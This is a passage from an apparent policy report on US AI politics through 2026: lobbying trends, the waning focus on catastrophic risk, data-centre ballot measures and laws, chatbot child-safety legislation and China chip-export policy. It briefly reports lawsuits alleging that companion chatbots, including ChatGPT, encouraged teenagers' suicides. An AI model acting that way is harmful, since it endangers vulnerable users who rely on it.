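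OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found that 460 organisations lobbied on AI in 2023 and 462 in 2024, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Going by these figures, lobbying appears to have stopped growing in 2024, the year when it supposedly changed Congress's mind.

But ABC News published these figures before the November election, so the 2024 figure can't cover a full year. Part-year counts tend to be low. For example, OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall* put the 2023 total at just over 350 after nine months, about a quarter below the final total. According to *AI Lobby Expands*, more than 550 organisations had lobbied on AI by the middle of 2024. A later OpenSecrets analysis, republished as Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, found that the number of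 clients grew by 44% between 2023 and 2024.

A second Public Citizen study agrees. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, counted individual lobbyists and added data centres to the search terms.

| Source | What it counts | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | Client-lobbyist relationships | 1,552 | 3,410 | No figure | No figure |
| Tanglis and O'Grady | Individual lobbyists | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 |
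| ABC News | Organisations | About 160 | 460 | 462 (part of the year) | No figure |
| Truthout | Organisations | No figure | No figure | 44% more than in 2023 | 774 |

The number of individual lobbyists rose by 66% in 2023, when concern about catastrophe peaked, by 40% in 2024 and by 15% in 2025.

None of these counts measures opposition to safety rules, because a form that mentions AI could concern self-driving cars, hospital software or a drone contract. Technology companies supplied only about 20% of the relationships in 2023, and advocacy groups another 12%. The Center for AI Safety's political arm has a lobbyist, who told ABC News that offering members of Congress technical help without asking them to support a bill was effective. Still, corporate interests accounted for 85% of the relationships, and ABC News reported that most AI lobbyists wanted to convince Washington that fears about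 AI were overblown.

Spending on lobbying also grew. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) reported that the technology industry spent $85.6 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2024, up from $68 million in 2023. OpenAI spent $800,000 in the first half of 2024, which was three times its spending in all of 2023 but a small part of the industry's total. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from work related to AI in 2025. They earned $37.2 million in the last quarter of 2025, 38% more than a year earlier, which implies about $27 million for the last quarter of 2024. The $130 million can't be compared directly with the Axios figures, because it covers only work related to AI and includes clients from every industry.

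### Four explanations

If lobbying caused the shift, lawmakers' support should have fallen first for the rules that companies disliked. Licensing did lose support, and the roadmap pleased IBM. But lobbying and concern about catastrophe rose together in 2023. The number of lobbyists who reported contacting the White House about AI nearly tripled, from 323 in the first quarter to 931 in the last, as officials prepared and then issued Biden's executive order. Companies hire lobbyists when they expect the government to act, so heavy lobbying can result from attention as well as reduce it.

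The industry was also divided. While Altman was asking for licences, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners". The volume of lobbying also doesn't reliably predict who wins. It was higher in 2025, when California passed SB 53, than in 2024, when SB 1047 failed. The stronger evidence for this explanation concerns individuals. Obernolte's remarks followed months of talks with IBM, though he may have taken those meetings because he already agreed with the company.

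Officials remained interested in AI as a whole, which counts against fading novelty as the explanation for the shift. In Downs's cycle, alarm normally gives way to boredom once people learn what a solution would require, so interest in the whole subject should have fallen. Instead, organisations were hiring 40% more lobbyists to talk to officials about AI, and state legislatures were busier with it than before. Craig Albright, a lobbyist for the software industry, told Axios that the dam on AI regulation had started to break in 2024, "not in Washington, but in statehouses across the country".

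Familiarity may have made lawmakers less afraid of AI. Senator Young told Politico that the more people learned about some AI models, the more comfortable they were with what the government had already done. People who are less worried because they have learned something, rather than because they are bored, can change their minds again when the facts change.

A third possible explanation is that nobody could point to a catastrophe, or even a near miss. This fits Lieu's request for a specific harm and the roadmap's firmer language on sexual abuse material. But nobody could point to a catastrophe in 2023 either, so this can't by itself explain why the two years differed. It could have mattered more as time passed, if lawmakers who had expected trouble within months saw none. Demonstrated harm isn't enough to produce a law, either. Parents whose children had died after online abuse campaigned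 throughout 2024 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which passed the Senate but not the House.

People who wanted rules on catastrophic risk could answer the demand for proof with rules that would apply only if a model developed a dangerous capability. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example in which a developer must have certain safeguards in place if its model becomes able to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Sceptics would lose nothing by accepting such a rule if they were right that models would never reach that point. By September 2024 sixteen companies had promised similar frameworks, but these were voluntary.

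The change of party control came too late to explain the events of the spring. Democrats held the White House and the Senate when Lieu changed his tone and Schumer published his roadmap, and the governor who vetoed SB 1047 is a Democrat. Republicans had controlled the House since January 2023, through both the rise and the fall in concern. Hawley, Romney and Moran, who supported some of the most ambitious proposals, are Republicans. The presidential race was close in April 2024, and nothing lawmakers told Politico suggests they were anticipating a Republican victory.

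The election helps explain how attention shifted afterwards. Axios reported in January 2025 that the new Republican majority's focus on deregulation was drowning out bipartisan anger about social media, and that debate was moving from companies' legal liability to how to win the technology race.

Lobbying and the lack of a demonstrated harm together explain the change in the spring of 2024 better than either does alone. Lobbyists gave lawmakers a reason to ask for proof of harm, and the advocates of licensing had none. This would explain why the change came in 2024 even though the evidence was no better in 2023. It is a guess, because nobody can test what would have happened without the lobbying.

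### Catastrophic risk as national security

There is good evidence that catastrophic risk stayed on the agenda as a national security issue. Romney's framework justified oversight of frontier models by the danger from terrorists and foreign adversaries. The roadmap recommended money for the AI Safety Institute and for assessing AI-enhanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In the national security section, the senators also asked committees to work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an enemy's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons data. They wanted experts to help define artificial general intelligence and estimate how likely and how risky it is. A summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap* includes long-term risk scenarios among the roadmap's priorities.

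Biden's memorandum then gave a federal body specific tests to carry out, which no hearing in 2023 had done. In December, Romney and his colleagues turned their framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill was meant to guard against catastrophic risks, though its title could also describe a bill to speed up AI development.

Framing the risk as a matter of security had drawbacks for people who feared extinction. National security officials are used to thinking about enemies, so misuse by terrorists or foreign states fitted easily into their work, while a system that escapes its own developers' control did not. MIRI's complaint about the Romney framework was an early sign of this. The memorandum still addressed loss of control, through tests for autonomous malicious behaviour, but it was mostly about using AI more. The security framing also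 linked the risk to competition with China, which politicians could cite for or against regulation. Moran, for instance, wanted to reduce extreme risks while letting American companies keep their competitive edge.

### How much one year's reporting can show

The claim that Washington turned away from catastrophic risk in 2024 rests on a few lawmakers' remarks, one Senate document and a veto in California. It depends heavily on two Politico articles, one on the funded fellows and one on the IBM campaign. Brendan Bordelon wrote both, and in each he explained lawmakers' views largely by who was paying the people around them. Both explanations could be right, but a reporter who looks for the influence of money will find fewer lawmakers who changed their minds for other reasons.

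Lieu's case shows how thin the evidence is. Politico compared his statements from 2023 and 2024, but in between he had become co-chair of a bipartisan task force. He had to agree on a report with Obernolte, which gave him reason to sound cautious whatever he believed.

The reporting does support the narrower claim that licensing had powerful sponsors in September 2023 and had dropped out of the Senate leadership's plans by May 2024. It is much harder to say whether members of Congress became less afraid of a catastrophe, since people can reject licensing and remain afraid. Researchers could investigate this by coding every hearing and floor speech on AI from 2022 to 2025 for the risks members raised and what they wanted done about them. They would also need to check the official record carefully, because AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, an entry in a database of AI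 policy documents, labels Romney's proposal as enacted.

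## Data centres and child safety in law and elections

Ted Lieu wanted someone to name the harm an AI law would prevent. Constituents can do this for data centres and chatbots, bringing legislators an electricity bill, a plan to build on the field next door or the story of a child who died. Both subjects have led to more laws than catastrophic risk has, though some of those laws do less than one would expect from the headlines.

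### Electricity, water and consent

A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes, and AI companies are planning sites of that size. The federal government has mostly tried to help them build faster. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency and told agencies to speed up power projects. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to open federal land to data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power and to shorten their environmental reviews. Biden had also offered federal land for AI data centres, six days before he left office.

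Supporters argue that data centres bring investment and keep America ahead in AI. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation puts past and planned spending on the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030, and also expects jobs and tax revenue, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). But it is hard to tell from a statewide total what one town would gain, and the chamber represents businesses.

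Whether data centres raise household bills depends partly on how utilities set prices. Suppose a utility with a million household customers builds power lines for a data centre at a cost of $50 million a year. If the households pay for the lines, each owes another $50 a year. If the data centre pays, they owe nothing extra for the lines, and their bills could fall if it also helps pay for existing ones. But new demand can raise the price of electricity itself until someone builds more power stations, no matter who pays for the lines.

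People in Ohio also told WVXU that they were worried about noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy about the projects. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) connects these complaints to an older fight over where polluting facilities go. In Memphis, Black-led groups have challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site and the lack of public oversight of the site. They want a say in whether companies build such places, which a fairer electricity price would not give them.

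The most sweeping federal proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop construction of new AI data centres nationwide until Congress enacts safeguards. Congress has not passed it. A national moratorium would also overrule towns that want a data centre, which is hard to reconcile with the movement's call for local consent.

### What voters decided in November

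On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose to limit the centres in 40 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Other counts are as high as 47, presumably because trackers disagree about what to include. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), for example, includes a measure only if the question itself is about data centres.

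The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) said that all ten states had voted to ban data centres, but Bonatesta's list supports only a weaker claim.

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 |
| Banned some, usually the large ones | 12 |
| Stopped development for six months | 3 |
| Added zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
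| Refused a rezoning, a site or a developer's terms | 6 |
| Gave a non-binding opinion | 9 |

Data centre bans of any kind passed in only five states. Many of the limits apply above a threshold, most often 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). That is roughly the electricity use of 20,000 homes. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

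About 77% of voters favoured restrictions. But they cast only 265,967 votes in total, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. That is well under 1% of the turnout in a normal midterm election. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so they probably came from places where people were already angry. Opposition is weaker but still common in the wider population. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

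The votes may not stop much construction soon. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead largely as planned. Nationally, more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined demand of 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. Owners of existing sites may be able to charge higher rents because the new limits protect them from competitors, according to National Law Review.

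Candidates who opposed data centres also did well. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points in a state that Trump had carried three times. Slade and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, found at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who backed a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. The list leaves out candidates who backed a moratorium and lost, so it can't show that the position helped. Democrats also gained a net 262 state legislative seats that week, which suggests that many of the 47 would have done well anyway.

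### The permitting law

The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance BAAJA, the permitting bill, to a final vote. Ten days later it passed the bill by 62 to 33, with 14 Democrats in favour. The House also passed it, and Trump signed it on 3 December, as CBS News reports in *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*.

The law runs to more than 400 pages, and most of it concerns permits. It sets a two-year timeline for major environmental reviews and gives opponents 150 days to bring many kinds of lawsuit, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). It also makes it harder for agencies to revoke permits.

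The law requires the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, to revise its pricing so that data centres pay for their share of the existing grid and for the extra costs of supplying them (Contractor, *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*). The protections cover sites that need more than 20 megawatts, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026). CBS News describes the rule as covering new generation as well as transmission, while Contractor describes it as a change to transmission pricing. The difference matters to households if a shortage of power stations is raising their bills. Households will not know how much the law protects them until FERC writes its rules.

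The vote therefore does not measure how Congress feels about data centres. Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, supported the bill partly because it would make data centres pay for extra capacity (Neenan, *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote*, 2026). Many large technology companies also supported it, perhaps because getting power sooner is worth much more to them than the cost of power lines. Christy Goldfuss of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, agreed with the parts on transmission and on shifting costs to data centres. But she told WBJB that those parts made up about a quarter of the bill and that the rest rewrote basic environmental laws (*House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk*, 2026). Some Democrats voted no because they expected a better deal in January, when their party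 would control both chambers.

### Children, chatbots and sexual images

Much of the recent lawmaking on child safety concerns companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Both families testified in the Senate the following month. Legislators can require companies to build chatbots that recognise talk of self-harm and direct users to help, even though a lawsuit can't establish how much a chatbot contributed to a death, since suicide usually has several causes.

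Sexual images are a simpler case. Anyone with a photograph of a classmate can use AI to produce a convincing nude picture of her, and the picture harms her whether or not viewers believe it is real.

Congress has passed one law on the subject, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a request. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. In March a House committee approved a group of children's online safety bills.

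| Measure | What it does or would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Punishes publication of intimate images without consent | Law since May 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue | Passed by the Senate, January 2026 |
| House online safety bills | Set rules for online services that children use | Approved by committee, March 2026 |
| BAAJA | Speeds up permits, charges data centres for grid costs | Law since December 2026 |
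| Ratepayer Protection Act | Asks state regulators to consider who pays for power upgrades | Passed by the House, failed in the Senate |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Stops construction of new AI data centres | Proposed |

States have gone further on chatbots. California, Connecticut, New York, Oregon and Washington regulate companion services, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). Their laws generally require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. Some state laws also require tools for parents or restrict features that encourage emotional dependence, according to the Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026). Companies that break the new rules may have to pay damages set by statute, and Orrick's *AI Law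 Center* (2026) warns them to expect class actions and attention from state attorneys general.

### Laws and bills by subject

Counts of AI laws vary. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, counted 84 that states had passed or enacted in the first half of 2026. New York University counted 109 over the same period, and 28 laws on data centres, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The best available comparison combines several counts.

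| Subject | State bills introduced in 2026 | State laws passed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Nearly 100 | At least 12 |
| Data centres | No figure | 28 by 1 July |
| Frontier-model safety | No figure | 1 by 1 July, in Illinois |

The chatbot figures come from Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), which found chatbot bills in 34 states and more new laws on chatbots than in any other category of AI legislation. These figures undercount child-safety legislation because they leave out laws on sexual deepfakes and on AI in schools, but they also include rules that protect adults. The data-centre figure could include laws that help the industry. For about 15 years, states did little about data centres except offer them tax breaks. According to Tech Policy Press, the first laws tightening restrictions in both Republican and Democratic states came in 2026.

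Illinois is the third state with a frontier-model law, after California and New York. The number is low partly because a rule in one large state can change what companies do in the other 49. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they sell them everywhere. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the country. Zoning rules apply only locally, so each town must write its own. One strong frontier law might therefore matter more than a dozen data-centre laws, a difference the table can't show.

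Counting bills is even less reliable. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) points out that most of the more than 1,000 state AI bills of 2025 did minor things such as setting up study committees. University of Florida researchers sorted that year's bills by topic and found that the largest group (20%) dealt with the government's own use of AI, according to AEI's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*.

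Counting proposals in Congress gives a different order. In November the law firm Crowell & Moring described the main AI proposals for the next session. It named three bills on data centres and six on frontier-model safety, including one that Representative Ro Khanna had not yet introduced. Of these nine, only BAAJA, a data-centre bill, has become law. The exact numbers mean little because lawyers chose the bills for their clients, but members of Congress clearly do write bills about dangerous models.

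### Why these laws pass

A member of Congress who votes against a child-safety bill may have to explain the vote to a parent who testified for it. This makes such bills politically risky to oppose, but they can still fail, as the Kids Online Safety Act repeatedly has.

Existing institutions also make lawmaking easier. A town can change its zoning rules, a state attorney general can sue a chatbot company for harming customers, and FERC already sets rules for transmission charges. AEI says the state bills of 2025 followed a consistent strategy of regulating where harms are easy to see and rules are easy to enforce. A law against losing control of AI would be hard to enforce, though states can require a company to produce a safety plan or an audit and check whether it did.

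Data-centre opponents can collect signatures and win in their own town without persuading a governor or the Senate, an advantage that child-safety campaigners lack. A town can't protect itself from an AI-made virus this way, because it would be at risk wherever the developer trained the model.

Both parties support action on data centres and child safety, but they often disagree about the details. Tech Policy Press found that Republicans were more likely to want strong age verification and parental supervision requirements in chatbot bills. Democrats and Republicans can agree that technology companies should pay for their data centres' electricity but disagree about gas pipelines. Agreeing on the problem is enough for sponsors to introduce a bill, but they still have to settle these disagreements before it passes.

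The federal government has also been more willing to let states regulate child safety and data centres than frontier models. Trump's December 2025 order asked for a national law that would override many state AI laws, but it exempted laws on child safety and data-centre infrastructure, with no such exemption for frontier-model laws.

Concern about child safety may even have helped the laws on frontier models. In the summer of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz on his proposal to stop states from regulating AI, but backed out because she thought the wording could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as MeriTalk reported in *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*. The Senate removed the whole proposal, which also left states free to regulate dangerous models.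 California passed SB 53 about ten weeks later, and both that law and the state's chatbot law took effect on 1 January 2026.

### Data centres and fear of catastrophe

Some opponents of data centres also fear that AI could kill everyone. William Lawrence, who won Michigan's 7th congressional district in November, was already known for opposing data centres when he took up this concern.

Lawrence had protested against data centres since autumn 2025. In May 2026 he argued that they put a huge burden on the grid, with no plan to supply the power cleanly, according to Mother Jones' *This Data Center Foe Just Won His Democratic House Primary in Michigan* (2026). He won the primary in August. In Mason, a town where a company wanted to build a data centre, he took 49% of the vote against two opponents.

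In September, after the warnings from AI companies and the Hugging Face hack, Will Lawrence called for a pause on advanced AI as well as a federal moratorium on data centres. He said at the launch that even a 1% chance of extinction would be too great, according to WKAR's *Lawrence calls for pause on advanced AI development, federal jobs program* (2026). By November he had combined the two issues in a speech, describing developers who ask a small town for its water and power and then admit that "if it goes poorly, we may kill everybody by accident". Democracy Now! quotes the speech in *Will Lawrence, Sunrise Movement Co-Founder, Elected to Congress on Anti-Data Center Platform* (2026).

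This order of events suggests that local opposition could sustain a campaign without any mention of extinction. It does not show whether the warning helped in November, because by then Lawrence was running on both issues and it was a very good year for Democrats. Emerson Hyde, a Republican farmer in Mason, backed him because of the data centre. "Right now, what's a bigger fight - a data centre or socialism?" he asked another Republican, according to Daily Excelsior's *AI fears are fuelling progressive Democrat's campaign in Michigan battleground district*. The other man also opposed the project but said he did not trust Lawrence.

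A spokesman for the Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett, said that Barrett agreed with Lawrence on the need for an aggressive AI policy and was exploring international treaties on advanced AI, but thought that Washington should not dictate local land use. WKAR reported that Barrett had also introduced a bill to ban offensive lethal AI weapons. But Michigan Public notes in *Will Lawrence rolls out plan for regulating Big Tech, data centers* (2026) that he had voted for the House version of the 2025 tax bill, which included the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. If his spokesman described his views accurately, the candidates disagreed more about data centres than about whether advanced AI needs controls.

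Other winners fit neither pattern. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan, wanted to pause both data centres and advanced models. Scott Wiener, elected to the House from San Francisco, is best known for writing California's bills on frontier models.

The ballot measures also help test whether the two concerns are connected, because they show what would satisfy the opponents. A 25-megawatt cap applies equally to a data centre that streams films and one that trains frontier models. National Law Review tells developers that they may do better if they generate their own power, pay for their own infrastructure and offer the community clear benefits. If towns accept those terms, companies will build the data centres without making the models any safer. A national moratorium would do more to slow AI by limiting the growth of computing power, though existing sites would keep running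 and companies could build abroad.

BAAJA also shows that opposing data centres because of household bills is different from wanting AI development to slow down. It makes data centres pay for the grid, which people worried about bills could welcome, but it also helps companies get power sooner, which gives people who want a slowdown reason to dislike it.

A survey could measure the overlap by asking opponents whether they would accept a nearby data centre that raised no bills and used little water. It could then ask those who still refused whether their reason was noise, distrust of technology companies or fear of what the AI systems inside might do. Few of the open answers in the August survey mentioned a broad distrust of AI, so the last group is probably small. But voters can elect a representative whose concerns they don't share. Hyde supported Lawrence because of a building project in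 Mason, and his district will have a representative who wants to pause advanced AI.

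## China competition and military use in security policy

Few constituents complain to legislators about chip exports or military software. Competition with China and military use reached the policy agenda mainly through officials, defence contractors and AI companies. Congress also passes a defence policy bill every year, which gives both issues a dependable route into law.

### The race argument, step by step

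People who put competition with China first usually argue that AI will decide which country has the strongest economy and armed forces, that America's lead is small enough to lose, and that safety rules would slow the United States but not China. A senator who accepts all three claims can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and still vote against a safety bill.

Technology executives have made this case most loudly. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The investor Marc Andreessen calls Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries far more than Andreessen about catastrophe, but he also warns that China could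 overtake America if it builds powerful AI first. In January 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China would probably win the "AI arms race" if Nvidia could sell it chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

The claim about national power has two versions, which can lead officials who both rank China first to opposite policies on selling it chips. In one version, whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) gains an advantage so large that nobody can catch up. Transformer traces this idea through the Biden administration, which tried to slow China by cutting off its supply of advanced chips. In the other version, the country whose technology everyone else uses wins. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, described victory as a world that runs on American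 technology, and on that view exporting chips can help the US win.

A long lead over China leaves America room for caution. Trump said in September 2026 that America was ahead by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If a rule made developers wait six weeks for testing before releasing each model, but let them keep training the next one, their lead in released products would shrink by six weeks in total, however many models they released. That is about 12% of a one-year lead. A rule that halted training would shrink the lead more, because each halt would add to the delay. Trump drew the opposite conclusion from his estimate, saying that a country in front should neither slow down nor share.

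Whether safety rules slow the leader also depends on the rule. Biden's executive order mainly required developers to report their safety tests, which takes far less time than building a model. Sacks said that the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", but China regulates its AI companies too.

Chinese policy fits poorly with the idea of a sprint to AGI. Transformer points out that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and that China promises only to "explore development paths" towards it in its latest five-year plan. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This evidence is weaker against the military version of the argument, because an army can benefit from AI that falls short of AGI, and a country can also catch up without announcing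 that it is trying.

### The charge that companies sold the story

Critics say that companies promoted the idea of a race with China because it serves their interests. The AI Now Institute argues that it brings them government support and makes any demand for accountability look like harm to the nation. Industry used the idea against a federal data protection law, against antitrust bills in 2022 and in the 2024 lobbying campaign over safety rules. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, by Transformer's account, and even cited it as a reason to loosen copyright. In 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", a claim that one official later concluded was a sales pitch.

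AI companies don't all profit from the same policy on China. Limits on chip exports to China close a large market to Nvidia, which says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Anthropic wants tighter limits, and the limits also hold back its Chinese competitors. These interests help explain how each company describes the race, but a company can profit from a claim that is true, so they aren't evidence of how close China is.

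The critics also have funding ties. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded two research groups that helped shape Biden's chip policy. Money from the same foundation, which is concerned with catastrophic risk, therefore supported both the case for chip restrictions on China and an attack on the thinking behind it.

### Mark Beall's two races

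In June 2025 the former Pentagon official Mark Beall told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that America was in two races with China. The first was for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage. He wanted America to win it by keeping its technology from the Chinese military, cutting regulation and getting AI to American forces in days instead of months. The second was a race to superintelligence, which Beall said "cannot be won – only survived". There he recommended a narrow dialogue with Beijing and possibly a treaty, if each side could verify what the other was doing.

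With Beall's distinction, a legislator who distrusts China can take the risk of extinction seriously and still support the rest of the hawks' programme. The distinction also exposes the main weakness of the race argument, which is that a lead over China offers no protection from a system that neither country can control.

The two races are hard to separate because they involve the same companies, the same chips and often the same models. Deregulation that helps an American company sell better software probably also helps it build more capable systems. One way to separate the races would be to speed up the use of existing models and restrict the training of much stronger ones. That distinction will be hard to maintain if companies use existing models to do the research for stronger ones.

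### Chip exports as a test

Decisions on export licences are better evidence of priorities than speeches, because refusing a licence costs an American company a sale. Under the export-control law of 2018, America should restrict exports that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, as quoted in a letter on the website of the Office of Rep. Meeks. From October 2022 the Biden administration applied this policy to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

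In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection, and the US government would collect a 25% charge, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Officials reportedly hoped that controlled sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips. The administration said the chips on sale were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). But Tom's Hardware put the H200 only one generation behind and judged it fully capable of training large modern models.

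A month later the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would deny such licences and began considering them case by case. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips between December and May, and the department approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD could receive 272,000 of them, or 31%. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Mast, who released the records, had said in February that he wanted "no Chinese military end-users", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026).

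The approvals are much weaker evidence of what China gained. No H200 chips had reached China by May. In July a Commerce official told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*), and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders because they were trying to build their own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

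In November 2026 the department changed direction.

| Date | Decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales | Looser |
| January 2026 | Commerce ends its presumption of denial | Looser |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Commerce approves 879,868 chips | Looser on paper, few deliveries |
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce restricts overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and foreign factories that make advanced chips for them | Tighter |
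| 23 November 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist | Tighter |

The November rule quickly led the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to cancel a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had already faced allegations of helping China get restricted chips. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents had investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025.

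These decisions suggest that for most of the year the administration treated keeping chips from China as one aim among several. It was willing to allow some sales for the revenue and in the hope of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Someone who holds the second version of the race argument would say that these sales were a way of competing, so the licences don't prove that officials cared less about China than they claimed.

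Congress has been stricter, at least in committee. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for Mast's bill to require licences for certain chips, despite the White House's opposition, according to Roll Call (2026). The defence law of December 2025 also authorises $150 million, but does not provide the money itself, to enforce limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and other technologies, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026).

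### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Supporters of tighter limits on chip exports want to include them in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Mast filed a chip-export amendment with the House Rules Committee in June 2026, but the defence bill that the House passed by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July contained nothing comparable. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on their chamber's version a week earlier, and Schumer cited the bill's cost and Trump's military actions involving Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) still had only a Senate committee's text to compare with the House bill in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

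As of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Speaker Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted chip restrictions in the final defence bill. The restrictions were still proposals on 1 December, when lawmakers were circulating different versions of the wording.

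The revised version of Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act is much stronger than the original. The original would make the Commerce Department notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could then block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. But the president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. The revised version avoids this problem because, according to Lau and colleagues, the law itself would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

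### One chip limit, two purposes

The idea of controlling AI through chips became popular partly among people worried about dangerous AI in general, not just competition with China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of American policy, traces the idea to researchers at and around Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Chips are physical, expensive and made by very few companies, which makes them easier to control than ideas or software. According to the essay, the focus narrowed in 2021 and 2022 from preventing misuse by anyone to holding back China.

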